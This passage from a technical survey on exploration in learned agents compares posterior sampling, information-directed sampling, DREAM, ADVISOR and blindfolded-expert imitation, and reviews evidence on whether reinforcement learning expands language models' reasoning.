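Posterior sampling can fail to gather useful information even when doing so wouldn't lower the expected immediate reward. For example, suppose that one of 1,024 items is the right one, and the agent can test any group of items at once. If the group contains the right item, the agent receives a reward of 1 divided by the size of the group. A larger group is more likely to contain the right item but gives a proportionally smaller reward, so every group of items that are still possible has the same expected reward. Information-directed sampling tests half of the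 remaining items each time and finds the right one in ten steps. Posterior sampling imitates an expert who knows the right item and tests it alone, so it tests one item at a time and needs about 512 tries on average.

Russo and Van Roy give a more practical example, a website that recommends products to a customer of unknown type. If the type were known, the site would fill the whole page with products for that type. Posterior sampling therefore picks one possible type and fills the page with products for it, even with no information about the customer. Information-directed sampling shows products for as many different types as fit on the page. With ten places on the page, it finds the customer's type about ten times as fast as posterior sampling.

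Seeking information isn't always better than posterior sampling, because an agent can seek the wrong kind. In another of their examples, the site may show its entire catalogue, and the customer always picks their favourite item. Showing everything is therefore the best choice, and the agent has nothing it needs to learn. But an agent that gets credit for any information about the latent starts leaving out the customer's favourites to find out how the remaining items rank. The agent only needs to know which action is best, which may not require learning the whole latent.

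An agent can also value information too narrowly. Suppose a safe arm pays out half the time, and a second arm has a 20% chance of paying out with probability 3/4 and an 80% chance of paying out with probability 1/4. One successful pull raises the second arm's expected payout to 0.46, which is still below 0.5. The knowledge gradient method values a pull only if its result could immediately change which arm looks best, so it never tries the second arm and loses 0.05 per step on average forever. Posterior sampling initially tries the second arm on one pull in five and eventually settles on the better arm.

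An imitator can't simply switch to information-directed sampling, because the rule needs $\Delta_t$, which the imitator can't compute without seeing the reward. The rule also counts only the information in the next observation. If the sign were three steps away, the first step towards it would reveal nothing, so the rule would assign that step no information value.

### Networks that learned to explore by naming the best action

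Unlike in these examples, an imitator of fully informed experts explores well in standard bandits. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a *decision-pretrained transformer*, which uses the type of network behind language models. In each training example, the network had to predict a five-armed bandit's best arm from a record of that bandit's pulls and payouts, and nothing in the training rewarded exploration.

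The method closely resembles counterfactual teaching, except that the pulls came from a separate, partly random policy instead of from the learner.

After training, the network's weights were fixed, and it was tested on new bandits, starting each with an empty record. It drew each arm from its own predictions and added the result to the record. Averaged over 200 bandits of 500 pulls each, it lost about as little reward as Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound method, which always pulls the arm with the highest plausible payout. In bandits where the arms' payouts followed a shared linear pattern, the network did nearly as well as a method that used the pattern, although the network's training records came from a method that did not.

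Lee and colleagues also tested it in Dark Room, a ten-by-ten grid where the agent can't see the goal and earns a reward only while standing on it. On 20 goals not in the training data, the network learned to find the goal within 40 episodes and ended up with a higher reward than a network trained by reinforcement learning to adapt over four episodes.

Their main theorem explains this by the equivalence with posterior sampling. The theorem assumes that the network fits the training distribution perfectly and that the recorded actions depend on the task only through what the records show. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) weakens the first assumption. It proves that a trained transformer approximates the expert's average recommendation given the history, with an error that depends on the size of the model class and how much the data-collecting policy differs from the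 expert. It also shows that transformers can represent a close approximation of Thompson sampling in linear bandits.

In tasks with several steps per episode, the theorem requires a change to the training that deliberately uses self-delusion. The network gets the record of earlier episodes, whose actions it treats as uninformative, and a separate list of the current episode's states and actions. It is trained to treat the actions in this list as the expert's, so once it has gone left, it acts as though an expert who knew the goal had gone left, and keeps heading for the same goal. In effect, it draws one latent per episode and commits to it, as the successful agent on the line did. When the next episode starts, the network discards the list and uses only what the results showed.

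The condition on the recorded actions matters in practice. *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) warns that a decision-pretrained transformer may explore too little, and that it may settle on a wrong arm if the policy that produced its records always pulled the best one. This would be the usual form of self-delusion, because the network learns that the most frequent arm in the record is the best.

Lee and colleagues' theorem is an idealisation even when the records are suitable. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested trained networks against two properties that every exact posterior sampler has:

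- Its choice depends only on the relevant totals, such as how often each arm has paid out, and not on the order of the pulls.
- If it continues the record with pulls and payouts drawn from its own predictions, its later action probabilities average out to its current ones.

The standard network doesn't predict payouts, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do to test the second property. All three networks violated the first property in each type of bandit the researchers tried, and both variants also violated the second. The violations occurred even when the networks' rewards closely matched those of Thompson sampling, and they persisted when the networks were built to ignore the order of the pulls. Good exploration in these bandits evidently doesn't require exact posterior sampling, so a network's good score doesn't show that it has posterior sampling's guarantees.

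The records don't have to contain rewards, which brings the method closer to imitation learning. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) replaced the rewards with comparisons that show only which of two actions or two whole episodes is better. Networks trained to predict the best action from these records still adapted to new tasks, including bandits in which the agent picks two arms at a time and learns only which one wins.

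### When trying the best guess is the best experiment

Standard bandits suit the imitator because the only way to learn about an arm is to pull it, and some expert would pull each arm, since any of them might be the best. More generally, Russo and colleagues say that posterior sampling works well when the best way to find the optimal action is to test the most promising ones. In bandits whose rewards are either 0 or 1, posterior sampling's losses grow as slowly as any method's can in the long run. Information-directed sampling still lost less in Russo and Van Roy's simulations of these bandits, which suggests that posterior sampling could be improved on over shorter periods.

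A related condition holds when the information is itself the reward. Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, consider a robot that must view as much as possible of an unknown structure. An oracle with the complete map sends it to the places with the most left to see, and visiting them also teaches the robot what kind of structure it is looking at. If the robot can move freely between viewpoints and each view adds less on average than it would have added earlier, imitating the oracle is provably near-optimal. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* gives a guarantee of at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best achievable result, minus the errors from training. The guarantee no longer holds when travel is limited, because the robot may then have to pass through unrewarding places to reach good ones.

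Imitation can also produce a sensible order of search. Choudhury and colleagues trained a path planner to imitate an oracle that always knew where the gap in a wall was. The gap was at the bottom in 70% of maps and at the top in 30%. The trained planner checked the bottom first and then searched along the wall. The most likely place for the gap was also the most promising way through, so the planner did not have to value information to check there first.

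Choudhury and colleagues add a case in which this fails. A robot is trapped in a dark room with a light switch and is penalized for every moment it stays. It can't see the door, so the best policy is to turn on the light and walk straight out. The oracle already knows where the door is and never touches the switch, so the robot imitating it learns to search in the dark.

Lee and colleagues' Dark Room has no switch. Every square is the goal in some episode, so each square has some latent whose expert would walk to it, and an imitator can find the goal by going where the experts go. If the room had a switch, the training labels would never include using it, and the network would keep searching square by square. For searches that depend on such indirect clues, *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) trains the network to choose queries that help it identify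 the hidden answer, rather than to copy an expert who already knows it.

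## Learning to explore from reward

A fully informed expert doesn't read the sign beside the two doors, so an imitator can't learn to read it from recordings or from the expert's answers. An agent can learn to read it from reward instead. Suppose the agent practises in many episodes with different latents, and training credits the reward behind a door to everything the agent did before going through it. Episodes in which the agent happened to read the sign then score higher, so training makes reading more common. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a policy this way, using reward over many tasks, so that the policy adapts to a new task from its own experience.

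### How later reward pays for information

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, describe the usual arrangement. Each *trial* draws one problem $\mu$, which corresponds to the latent, and the agent goes through $N+1$ episodes of that problem. It spends one episode exploring and then tries to collect reward in the remaining $N$. Let $\tau$ be the record of the exploration episode, and $V^{\text{task}}(\tau;\mu)$ the total reward the agent can expect in the later episodes after seeing $\tau$. Training maximises

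$$J(\pi_{\text{explore}}, \pi_{\text{task}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\;\tau \sim \pi_{\text{explore}}}\big[V^{\text{task}}(\tau;\mu)\big].$$

The reward earned during the exploration episode does not count. If there are 100 doors and a sign names the right one, an agent that spends this episode trying a door has a 2% chance of choosing correctly in the next episode, while an agent that reads the sign always chooses correctly. The objective therefore favours reading the sign, even if no demonstrator ever did it.

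The most direct method trains a single recurrent network end to end on this objective. The network's memory carries over from one episode to the next, and when a later episode goes well, training also strengthens the earlier choices that supplied the information it used. RL² (2016) is the standard example. With enough capacity, such a network can represent the best possible strategy.

### Why end-to-end training gets stuck

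That strategy can be hard to learn from reward. Suppose the sign shows a symbol, and the agent hasn't yet learned which door each symbol stands for. It reads the sign, picks a wrong door and gets no reward, so training makes reading less likely. The agent then sees fewer symbols and has fewer chances to learn what they mean. Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because good exploration earns reward only once the agent can use what it finds, which it can learn to do only by exploring well.

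They isolate the effect in a small bandit. In the exploration episode, one action reveals the problem and the others reveal nothing. In the later episode, only one action gives a reward of 1, and which action that is depends on the problem. An agent that takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise follows its current estimates, at first takes the revealing action only about once in $|\mathcal{A}|/\epsilon$ exploration episodes, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With eight actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is once in 80. Each time, it sees only one of the possible problems, and it has to learn the right response to each problem separately.

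### DREAM: find out what an informed agent would need to know

Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, gets around this with a label. In training, every problem carries a unique number, such as the number of a kitchen in which a robot learns to cook. The number doesn't describe the kitchen, but a network can memorise what works in kitchen 12. Training has four parts:

1. An encoder turns the label $\mu$ into a code $z$, and a task policy $\pi_{\text{task}}(a \mid s, z)$ learns from reward with this code as input. It doesn't depend on exploration, because the label already identifies the problem.
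2. A penalty removes from the code whatever the task policy does not use. If the label implies both where the flour is and what colour the walls are, only the flour stays in.
3. A decoder $q(z \mid \tau)$ learns to guess the code from the record of an exploration episode.
4. An exploration policy learns to produce records from which the decoder can guess the code.

The encoder and the task policy together maximise

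$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_{\text{task}}}(z;\mu)\big] - \lambda\, I(z;\mu),$$

where $I(z;\mu)$ is the mutual information between code and label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the exploration policy receives the reward

$$r^{\text{explore}}_t = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\log\frac{q(z \mid \tau_{:t+1})}{q(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\right] - c,$$

which is the improvement in the decoder's guess, minus a small charge $c$ for the time. In a new kitchen there is no useful label. The agent explores, the decoder produces a code from what it found, and the task policy acts on that code.

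The task policy is, in effect, a fully informed expert that DREAM trains. DREAM uses this expert only to establish which facts matter, whereas an imitator would copy its choices. The exploration policy can find those facts by any means, including actions the expert would never take. Unlike information-directed sampling, it also plans ahead. The logarithms add up over an episode to the total improvement in the guess, so a walk towards a distant sign is rewarded at the end.

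Training on separate objectives could in principle keep the agent from earning the highest reward. Liu and colleagues prove that DREAM's objectives are *consistent*, meaning that if training finds the optimum of each, the agent earns as much in the later episodes as one that knew the label. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the optimum, that the exploration episode is long enough, and that the environment is *ergodic*, which rules out irreversible changes such as a door locking for good. Under these assumptions, the exploration policy can reach everything that distinguishes one problem from another and recover the whole code. The task policy already acts optimally when it has the code.

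If the exploration episode is too short for that, the guarantee no longer holds. The objective measures information in bits, not by how much reward it leads to, so the exploration policy may collect a two-bit fact that adds little reward instead of a one-bit fact that adds a lot.

### What the comparison showed

Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with three end-to-end methods and with posterior sampling. They calculated the results for posterior sampling instead of training a network, assuming exact beliefs and a perfect policy for every problem. Posterior sampling's shortfall therefore comes from the strategy, not from poor training.

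| Task | What the agent has to find out | DREAM | End-to-end methods | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with useful and useless buses | Where four coloured buses go | Optimal; ignores the useless buses | No better than without exploring | Below optimal; rides one bus it guesses is right |
| Grid with a map | The same, shown on the map | Optimal; goes to the map | No better than without exploring | Below optimal; never goes to the map |
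| Cooking | What each fridge contains | Near-optimal, also in an unseen kitchen | One method sometimes checks the fridges, with returns 3.8 times lower | Below optimal |
| 3D room with a sign behind a barrier | The colour of the object to collect | Reads the sign and succeeds | Rewards near zero; the agent avoids all objects | Below optimal |

When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty on the code, the agent wasted its exploration on the useless buses. The tasks favour DREAM, since they were designed to require exploration that looks different from the task itself. Liu and colleagues say that in older benchmarks, such as one where a robot must run at an unknown speed, trying one speed after another is already the best strategy. Their results are also averages over only three training runs.

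Newer work uses imitation instead of reinforcement learning for many of these tasks. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents ASTEROID, which extends the decision-pretrained transformer of the previous section. The student first attempts a problem on its own for several episodes. A fully informed expert then solves the same problem from the start, and the student learns to predict the expert's whole episode from the record of its own attempts.

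With three doors and one prize, the untrained student picks at random. After one round of training, it returns to a door if it found the prize there and avoids it otherwise. After another round, it goes to the last remaining door when its record contains two failed attempts. Like the decision-pretrained transformer, it keeps to one guess for a whole episode, whereas the DAgger student wavered.

ASTEROID needed up to about 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning on simulated manipulation tasks. In ten trials on a real robot that had to find and lift a cube without cameras, it raised the success rate by 40 percentage points over cloning. In a simulated task with only a wrist camera, it succeeded in about 78% of attempts, compared with 50% for a controller that used Claude Opus 5.5 to write its programs during the task.

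But ASTEROID approximates posterior sampling and, as Poddar and colleagues acknowledge, can't find information that requires actions no expert takes, so it does not replace DREAM in tasks where the agent must read a map or a sign.

### Imitating only where imitation works

A learner with both an expert and a reward could use each where it helps. Robotics groups have good reason to keep the expert, since Song and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning from the robot's own observations failed to learn to walk at all. But the expert may be "impossibly good", meaning that it acts on information the student can't get. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that copying such an expert can fail, and that it works under a condition that, roughly, requires the student's history to determine the hidden state.

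A common compromise is to clone the expert and then continue with reinforcement learning. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give an example in which this is worse than never having had an expert. One of four doors gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code. The other three are unlocked. One of them gives 2 and the other two give −2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert always opens the door that gives 2. A student that copies the expert opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and gets −2/3 on average, when its best option is to enter the code and get 1. To learn to do that by reinforcement learning, it would first have to unlearn what it copied and then find the code by chance.

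Their method, ADVISOR, decides separately for each situation how much to imitate. A second, auxiliary policy trains purely by imitation and shows how well a student can predict the expert there. The main policy then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + (1 - w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}\big], \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha D(s)},$$

where $D(s)$ is the relative entropy between the expert's policy and the auxiliary one, and $\alpha$ is a constant. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the auxiliary policy gives this action probability $p$, the weight is simply $p^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, a predictable expert ($p = 0.99$) gets a weight of 0.96. At the doors, where $p = 1/3$, the weight is 0.01, and the student learns almost entirely from reward.

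On the door task, ADVISOR reached the optimal reward of 1. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, imitation −0.59, and the best fixed combination of the two −0.17. Reinforcement learning alone never found the code, so ADVISOR presumably learned it through the imitation term. A student can copy the code from an expert because it is the same in every episode. In a simulated house where the robot had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of episodes after full training, against 79% for reinforcement learning. In a search for household objects, ADVISOR was well ahead early in training (23% against 11%), but reinforcement learning finished slightly ahead, at 32% against 30%.

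The weight measures whether a student can predict the expert, not whether it should follow the expert. Suppose the sign is at the entrance of a corridor that leads to the two doors. Every expert walks straight down the corridor, so the auxiliary policy predicts this perfectly. The weight is therefore close to 1, and the student learns to walk past the sign. The weight drops only at the doors, after the student has passed the sign.

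Sometimes the problem is that the expert is not very good, rather than that it knows more than the student. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) address this case in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, using recordings that show states but not actions. Their agent keeps comparing its own results with the quality of the expert's guidance and relies on whichever seems better. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learning method without an expert.

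### Exploring without the true reward

Two methods from 2025 explore without a reward function from the designer. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, start from adversarial imitation and add two reasons to explore. The agent gets a bonus for situations and actions it has rarely tried, which helps it learn an accurate substitute for the reward. It also gets a curiosity reward wherever a model trained on the expert's recordings mispredicts what happens next. Without the bonus for rare situations, the objective is

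$$\min_\pi\,\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; J(\pi_{\text{exp}}, r) - J(\pi, r) - \lambda\,\text{Int}(\pi),$$

where $\text{Int}(\pi)$ is the total curiosity reward that the policy $\pi$ expects to collect. For $\lambda > 0$, the best policy under this objective generally differs from the expert's. Zhao and colleagues report higher scores than the expert's on Atari games and simulated robots, with fewer demonstrations than earlier work.

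Curiosity could lead an agent to the sign, because the expert's recordings don't show what is written there, but it would lead the agent just as readily to any other place the expert skipped. Curiosity also rewards randomness, because even a perfect model keeps mispredicting random outcomes. On the icy road, the agent would get curiosity reward for skidding. Whether novelty coincides with success depends on the task. It does in many video games, where a player who keeps seeing new screens is usually getting further.

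*Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) restricts the agent's exploration to behavior the demonstrators showed. In the paper's example, someone asks a robot for "a cup" when there are several on the table. The robot should try one cup after another, without waving its arm about or picking up a plate. A policy cloned from the demonstrations would pick up plausible cups, but it might keep picking up the same one.

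To prevent this, they train a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state, a record of states already visited, and a number that says how much of the possible ground the record and the demonstrator's next steps cover together. When the robot acts, it asks for high coverage and feeds in its own record, and the network chooses demonstrated actions that lead somewhere new. With a finite number of states, coverage is

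$$\text{cov} = \Big(\sum_s \frac{1}{N(s) + \lambda}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $N(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$ and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Take two cups and $\lambda = 1$. After one attempt at cup A, another attempt at A brings the coverage to 0.75, and an attempt at B brings it to 1. If demonstrators chose B in 5% of recordings, a clone needs 20 attempts on average before it tries B, while an ideal explorer of this kind tries it second.

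Behavioural exploration needs varied demonstrations, but no reward or practice during training. It can't find the sign unless some demonstrator went there.

### The same dispute in language models

A language model first learns to imitate human text by predicting it. Developers then often train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this leads to solutions that the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, could not have reached by repeated sampling. They usually measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

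*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't teach models to solve new problems. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found a valid derivation for 24 of them. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did let models solve new problems.

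The training algorithm may explain why. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a common version rewards each attempt by how much better it does than the average of its group. If all attempts at a problem fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from them. A solution that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts is missing from 99.2% of groups of eight. Likewise, training can't reinforce reading the sign if the agent never reads it.

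Other experiments from 2025 pointed the opposite way. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) describes how Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

Qu's own experiment helps to reconcile the two results: reinforcement learning needed a few early successes but could build a great deal on them. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. They performed each operation perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none. The third solved 48% on a single attempt; before reinforcement learning, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000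 training problems at least once. When one of the unsuccessful models was first given 100 examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning raised its pass@64 from 18% to 48%.

Most of the 2026 evidence from mathematics supports Yue and colleagues:

- Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points on average across five models. A curriculum that added a teacher's solutions to a few of the hardest problems beat the base models by 9.8 points, so that gain was not due to reward alone.
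- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B, an open model, by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training did add a modest improvement in reasoning.
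- Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write its own solutions but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next word fragments differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. At 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of problems and the trained model only 61.4%, so training had also cost some variety.

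Reinforcement learning seems to extend the range of problems a model can solve in tasks with many rounds of action and feedback. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested questions that need two searches, the second of which depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, though a five-to-one split could easily be chance.

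Zhai and colleagues' comparison with imitation is stronger. A model trained on expert solutions to the same training problems missed nine questions that the reinforcement learning model solved, while the reverse happened only once. They constructed the expert solutions from notes that mark the relevant paragraphs in advance. The imitator was therefore copying a fully informed expert, which may be why it did worse than even the base model.

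*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that, on four interactive benchmarks, a model trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning kept its advantage over the base model as the number of attempts grew. The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes, but mostly no better at choosing individual actions. When both models continued from the same error in a programming task, the trained model succeeded in 38.5% of cases and the base model in 22.9%. The advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the models had only a few rounds.

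Part of the disagreement comes from how success is measured. A language model gives every text some probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually produce any solution. Reinforcement learning can only change how many attempts it takes, but in long tasks this can determine whether finding a solution is feasible in practice. A model that gets each of 30 necessary steps right with probability 0.7 succeeds about once in 44,000 attempts, and raising that probability to 0.9 makes it about once in 24. The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much longer training of the largest models.

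### What exploring by reward costs

The methods differ in what they require during training and in whether they can find an action that no demonstrator took.

| Method | True reward | Practice in the environment | Expert | New actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end meta-reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DREAM | Yes, with problem labels | Yes | No | Yes |
| ADVISOR | Yes | Yes | Answers queries | Yes, where the expert is hard to predict |
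| Double exploration (Zhao and colleagues) | No | Yes | Recordings | Yes |
| Behavioural exploration | No | No | Varied recordings | No |
| ASTEROID | Only as feedback in the record | Yes | Solves each training problem | No |

The agent may need a lot of practice. Weihs and colleagues trained for 50 million steps on one of their navigation tasks and 100 million on the other. That is feasible in a simulator, but no company could let a car learn about ice this way on public roads. If the simulator lacks the sign, or shows it in a different place, the agent learns to explore in a way that fits the simulator but not real roads.

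Reward also has to cover everything the designer cares about, including what happens during exploration. DREAM's objective ignores the reward of the exploration episode, apart from the small penalty for time. A robot cook that smashes jars to see what is in them therefore scores as well as one that opens the lids just as quickly. The jars would stay broken in a real kitchen, whereas a simulator restores them before the next episode.

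A model that earns more total reward doesn't necessarily act more carefully. When Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations, the trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases in the programming task and 42.8% in a frozen-lake game. They warn that this matters for work on databases or financial accounts, where an agent may not be able to undo a mistake.

Unlike the cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues, an agent trained by reward may also do things that no demonstrator would do. Designers can penalize the harms they foresee, but they have to think of a harm, such as smashing jars, before the robot causes it. A human cook's demonstrations rule out smashing jars without anyone having to mention it.

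## Demonstrations that contain exploration

An imitator can also learn to read the sign beside the two doors from demonstrators who need to read it themselves. If nobody told the demonstrators which door was correct, they would read the sign and go through the door it marked as correct, and the recordings would show both actions. The imitator can copy these actions without a reward or an expert to consult.

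Training on recordings of a demonstrator who doesn't know the latent also avoids self-delusion. The demonstrator has to choose from the history alone, so the probability of each action given the history is the same for every latent. As in counterfactual teaching, these probabilities cancel out of the conditional belief and leave the interventional one. Ordinary cloning then converges to the demonstrator's policy, which the imitator can represent because that policy depends only on the history. If the demonstrator explores Bayes-optimally, a perfect clone does too. The action probabilities no longer cancel if the demonstrator knows something about the latent that the history doesn't contain.

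### Blindfolded experts

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from human demonstrators. The recordings still included the hidden part, and the clone received it both in training and in use. The clone therefore had more information than its demonstrator, which reverses the usual situation in this field.

The first experiments used two video games from Procgen, a collection that generates a new level for every episode. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. In the other, the player collects coloured keys to open locks on the way to a gem. Informed demonstrators saw the whole level, and blindfolded ones saw only their immediate surroundings. For each group, the researchers kept 4,000 successful recordings from 200 levels and trained a network with memory on them.

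Both clones came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the blindfolded experts' clone improved steadily during training, while the informed experts' clone got slightly worse.

Blindfolded players needed 51.6 steps per maze on average, compared with 28.6 for informed players, so their recordings contained nearly twice as much data. To check whether the extra data explained the difference, Zisselman and colleagues collected more recordings of informed players in the same 100 mazes.

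| Demonstrators | Recordings | Total steps | Score on unseen mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Informed, with extra recordings | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

The extra data made little difference. Even a clone that other researchers had trained on a million steps from 200 mazes scored only 4.46.

In another experiment, people steered a real robot arm to insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes, watching through two cameras on the robot's wrist. Software masked the hole in the video for the blindfolded demonstrators, so they had to turn the peg until it fitted. They turned the arm through about a quarter of a circle per demonstration, compared with about a seventh for informed demonstrators.

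The researchers also tried a cruder blindfold that added random noise to every pixel. They trained clones on demonstrations with a square and a star, then tested them on those two shapes as well as a plus and an ellipse.

| What the demonstrator saw | Demonstrations that succeeded | Square | Star | Plus (unseen) | Ellipse (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
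| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Moderate noise worked nearly as well as the mask. At the highest noise level, the demonstrators failed in 42% of attempts, and the clone copied their poor performance. With the mask, the clone improved even on the shapes it had trained on. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who can't rely on sight also shows how to cope with changes in lighting and errors in the arm's movement.

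The peg insertion experiment did not control for data volume as the maze experiment did. Each group gave the same number of demonstrations, but the blindfolded demonstrations were up to 2.8 times as long. Length alone is unlikely to explain such large improvements, because extra data helped so little in the maze.

### What the bound says about new tasks

Zisselman and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem. Let $m$ be the number of tasks demonstrated and $n$ the number of demonstrations of each. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the task and whatever the demonstrator bases actions on, so a blindfold lowers $I$. Averaged over tasks, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ and up to constants,

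$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim RT\left(e_{\text{dem}} + e_{\text{fit}} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|\mathcal{A}|\log(|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for each task, $e_{\text{dem}}$ is how often the demonstrator departs from it, and $e_{\text{fit}}$ is the share of recorded actions that the clone gets wrong. The last term shrinks with more demonstrations of each task. The square-root term is the error from moving to new tasks. Either reducing $I$ to a quarter or demonstrating four times as many tasks halves it.

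The blindfold may raise $e_{\text{dem}}$, because a demonstrator who has to search takes detours. Zisselman and colleagues argue that this term is typically zero if only eventual success counts, since a detour that reaches the goal is then as good as a direct route. For tasks where every step matters, they cite a bound of order $\log T$, which doesn't constrain the error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

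The theorem supports the direction of the effect but can't predict its size. The gap can't exceed $R$, so the bound is informative only when the bracket is below $1/T$. With four actions, 500 steps, one unit of information and 95% confidence, reaching that point takes about five million mazes, ignoring constants. The proof also assumes a finite set of actions, so it doesn't cover the robot arm.

### Generalising to new tasks is a different problem

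The clone sees the whole maze in the picture, so these results don't show that blindfolding the demonstrator helps an imitator identify a hidden latent faster. A clone that could work out the route from the picture would walk straight to the cheese, as the informed demonstrators do, but 200 mazes are evidently too few for a clone to learn to do this in a new maze. Searching from corridor to corridor works in any maze and is easier to learn.

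With enough mazes, the clone of the informed players should catch up and then do better, because its routes would be about half as long. But more recordings of informed experts never help in the two-door task, because those experts don't read the sign. Blindfolding the experts helps there because it removes knowledge that the imitator lacks.

### An expert that has to search the rooms

Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, studied a task in which the student lacks something the expert may know. A robot in a simulated home has to find as many objects of one kind as it can, such as chairs, within a given number of steps. The student is Uni-NaVid, an existing navigation model that receives video and written instructions, including the number of steps left. It has no map. Three experts supplied demonstrations:

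- The object-level expert had the full map and the position of every target, so it only had to plan a route.
- The room-level expert had the layout and visible contents of the rooms it had entered, plus whatever it could glimpse through doorways. It also had statistics from other homes.
- The frontier expert headed for the edge of the explored area, with no estimate of where targets were likely to be.

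The room-level expert chooses its next room from records of similar choices in other homes. Each record $i$ gives the number of targets found, $r_i$, the steps used, $d_i$, and the situation afterwards, $s_i'$. With $b$ steps left, the estimated value of room $v$ is

$$\hat Q(s, b, v) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big[r_i + \hat V(s_i', b - d_i)\big],$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and $\hat V$ is the estimated value of the best choice that follows. An empty corridor can therefore be worth entering if it leads to promising rooms and enough steps remain. Meher and colleagues don't claim that this rule is Bayes-optimal, but it does plan for what the expert may find later.

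They trained a student on each expert's demonstrations, keeping the homes, step limits and number of training examples the same, and tested the students in ten new homes. The table gives the average share of reachable targets found.

| Source of demonstrations | Expert, 400 steps | Student, 400 steps | Expert, 2,000 steps | Student, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level expert | 99.8% | 45.0% | 100.0% | 65.5% |
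| Room-level expert | 91.6% | 58.0% | 98.0% | 72.7% |
| Frontier expert | 52.1% | 44.5% | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| None (before this training) | – | 35.5% | – | 44.8% |

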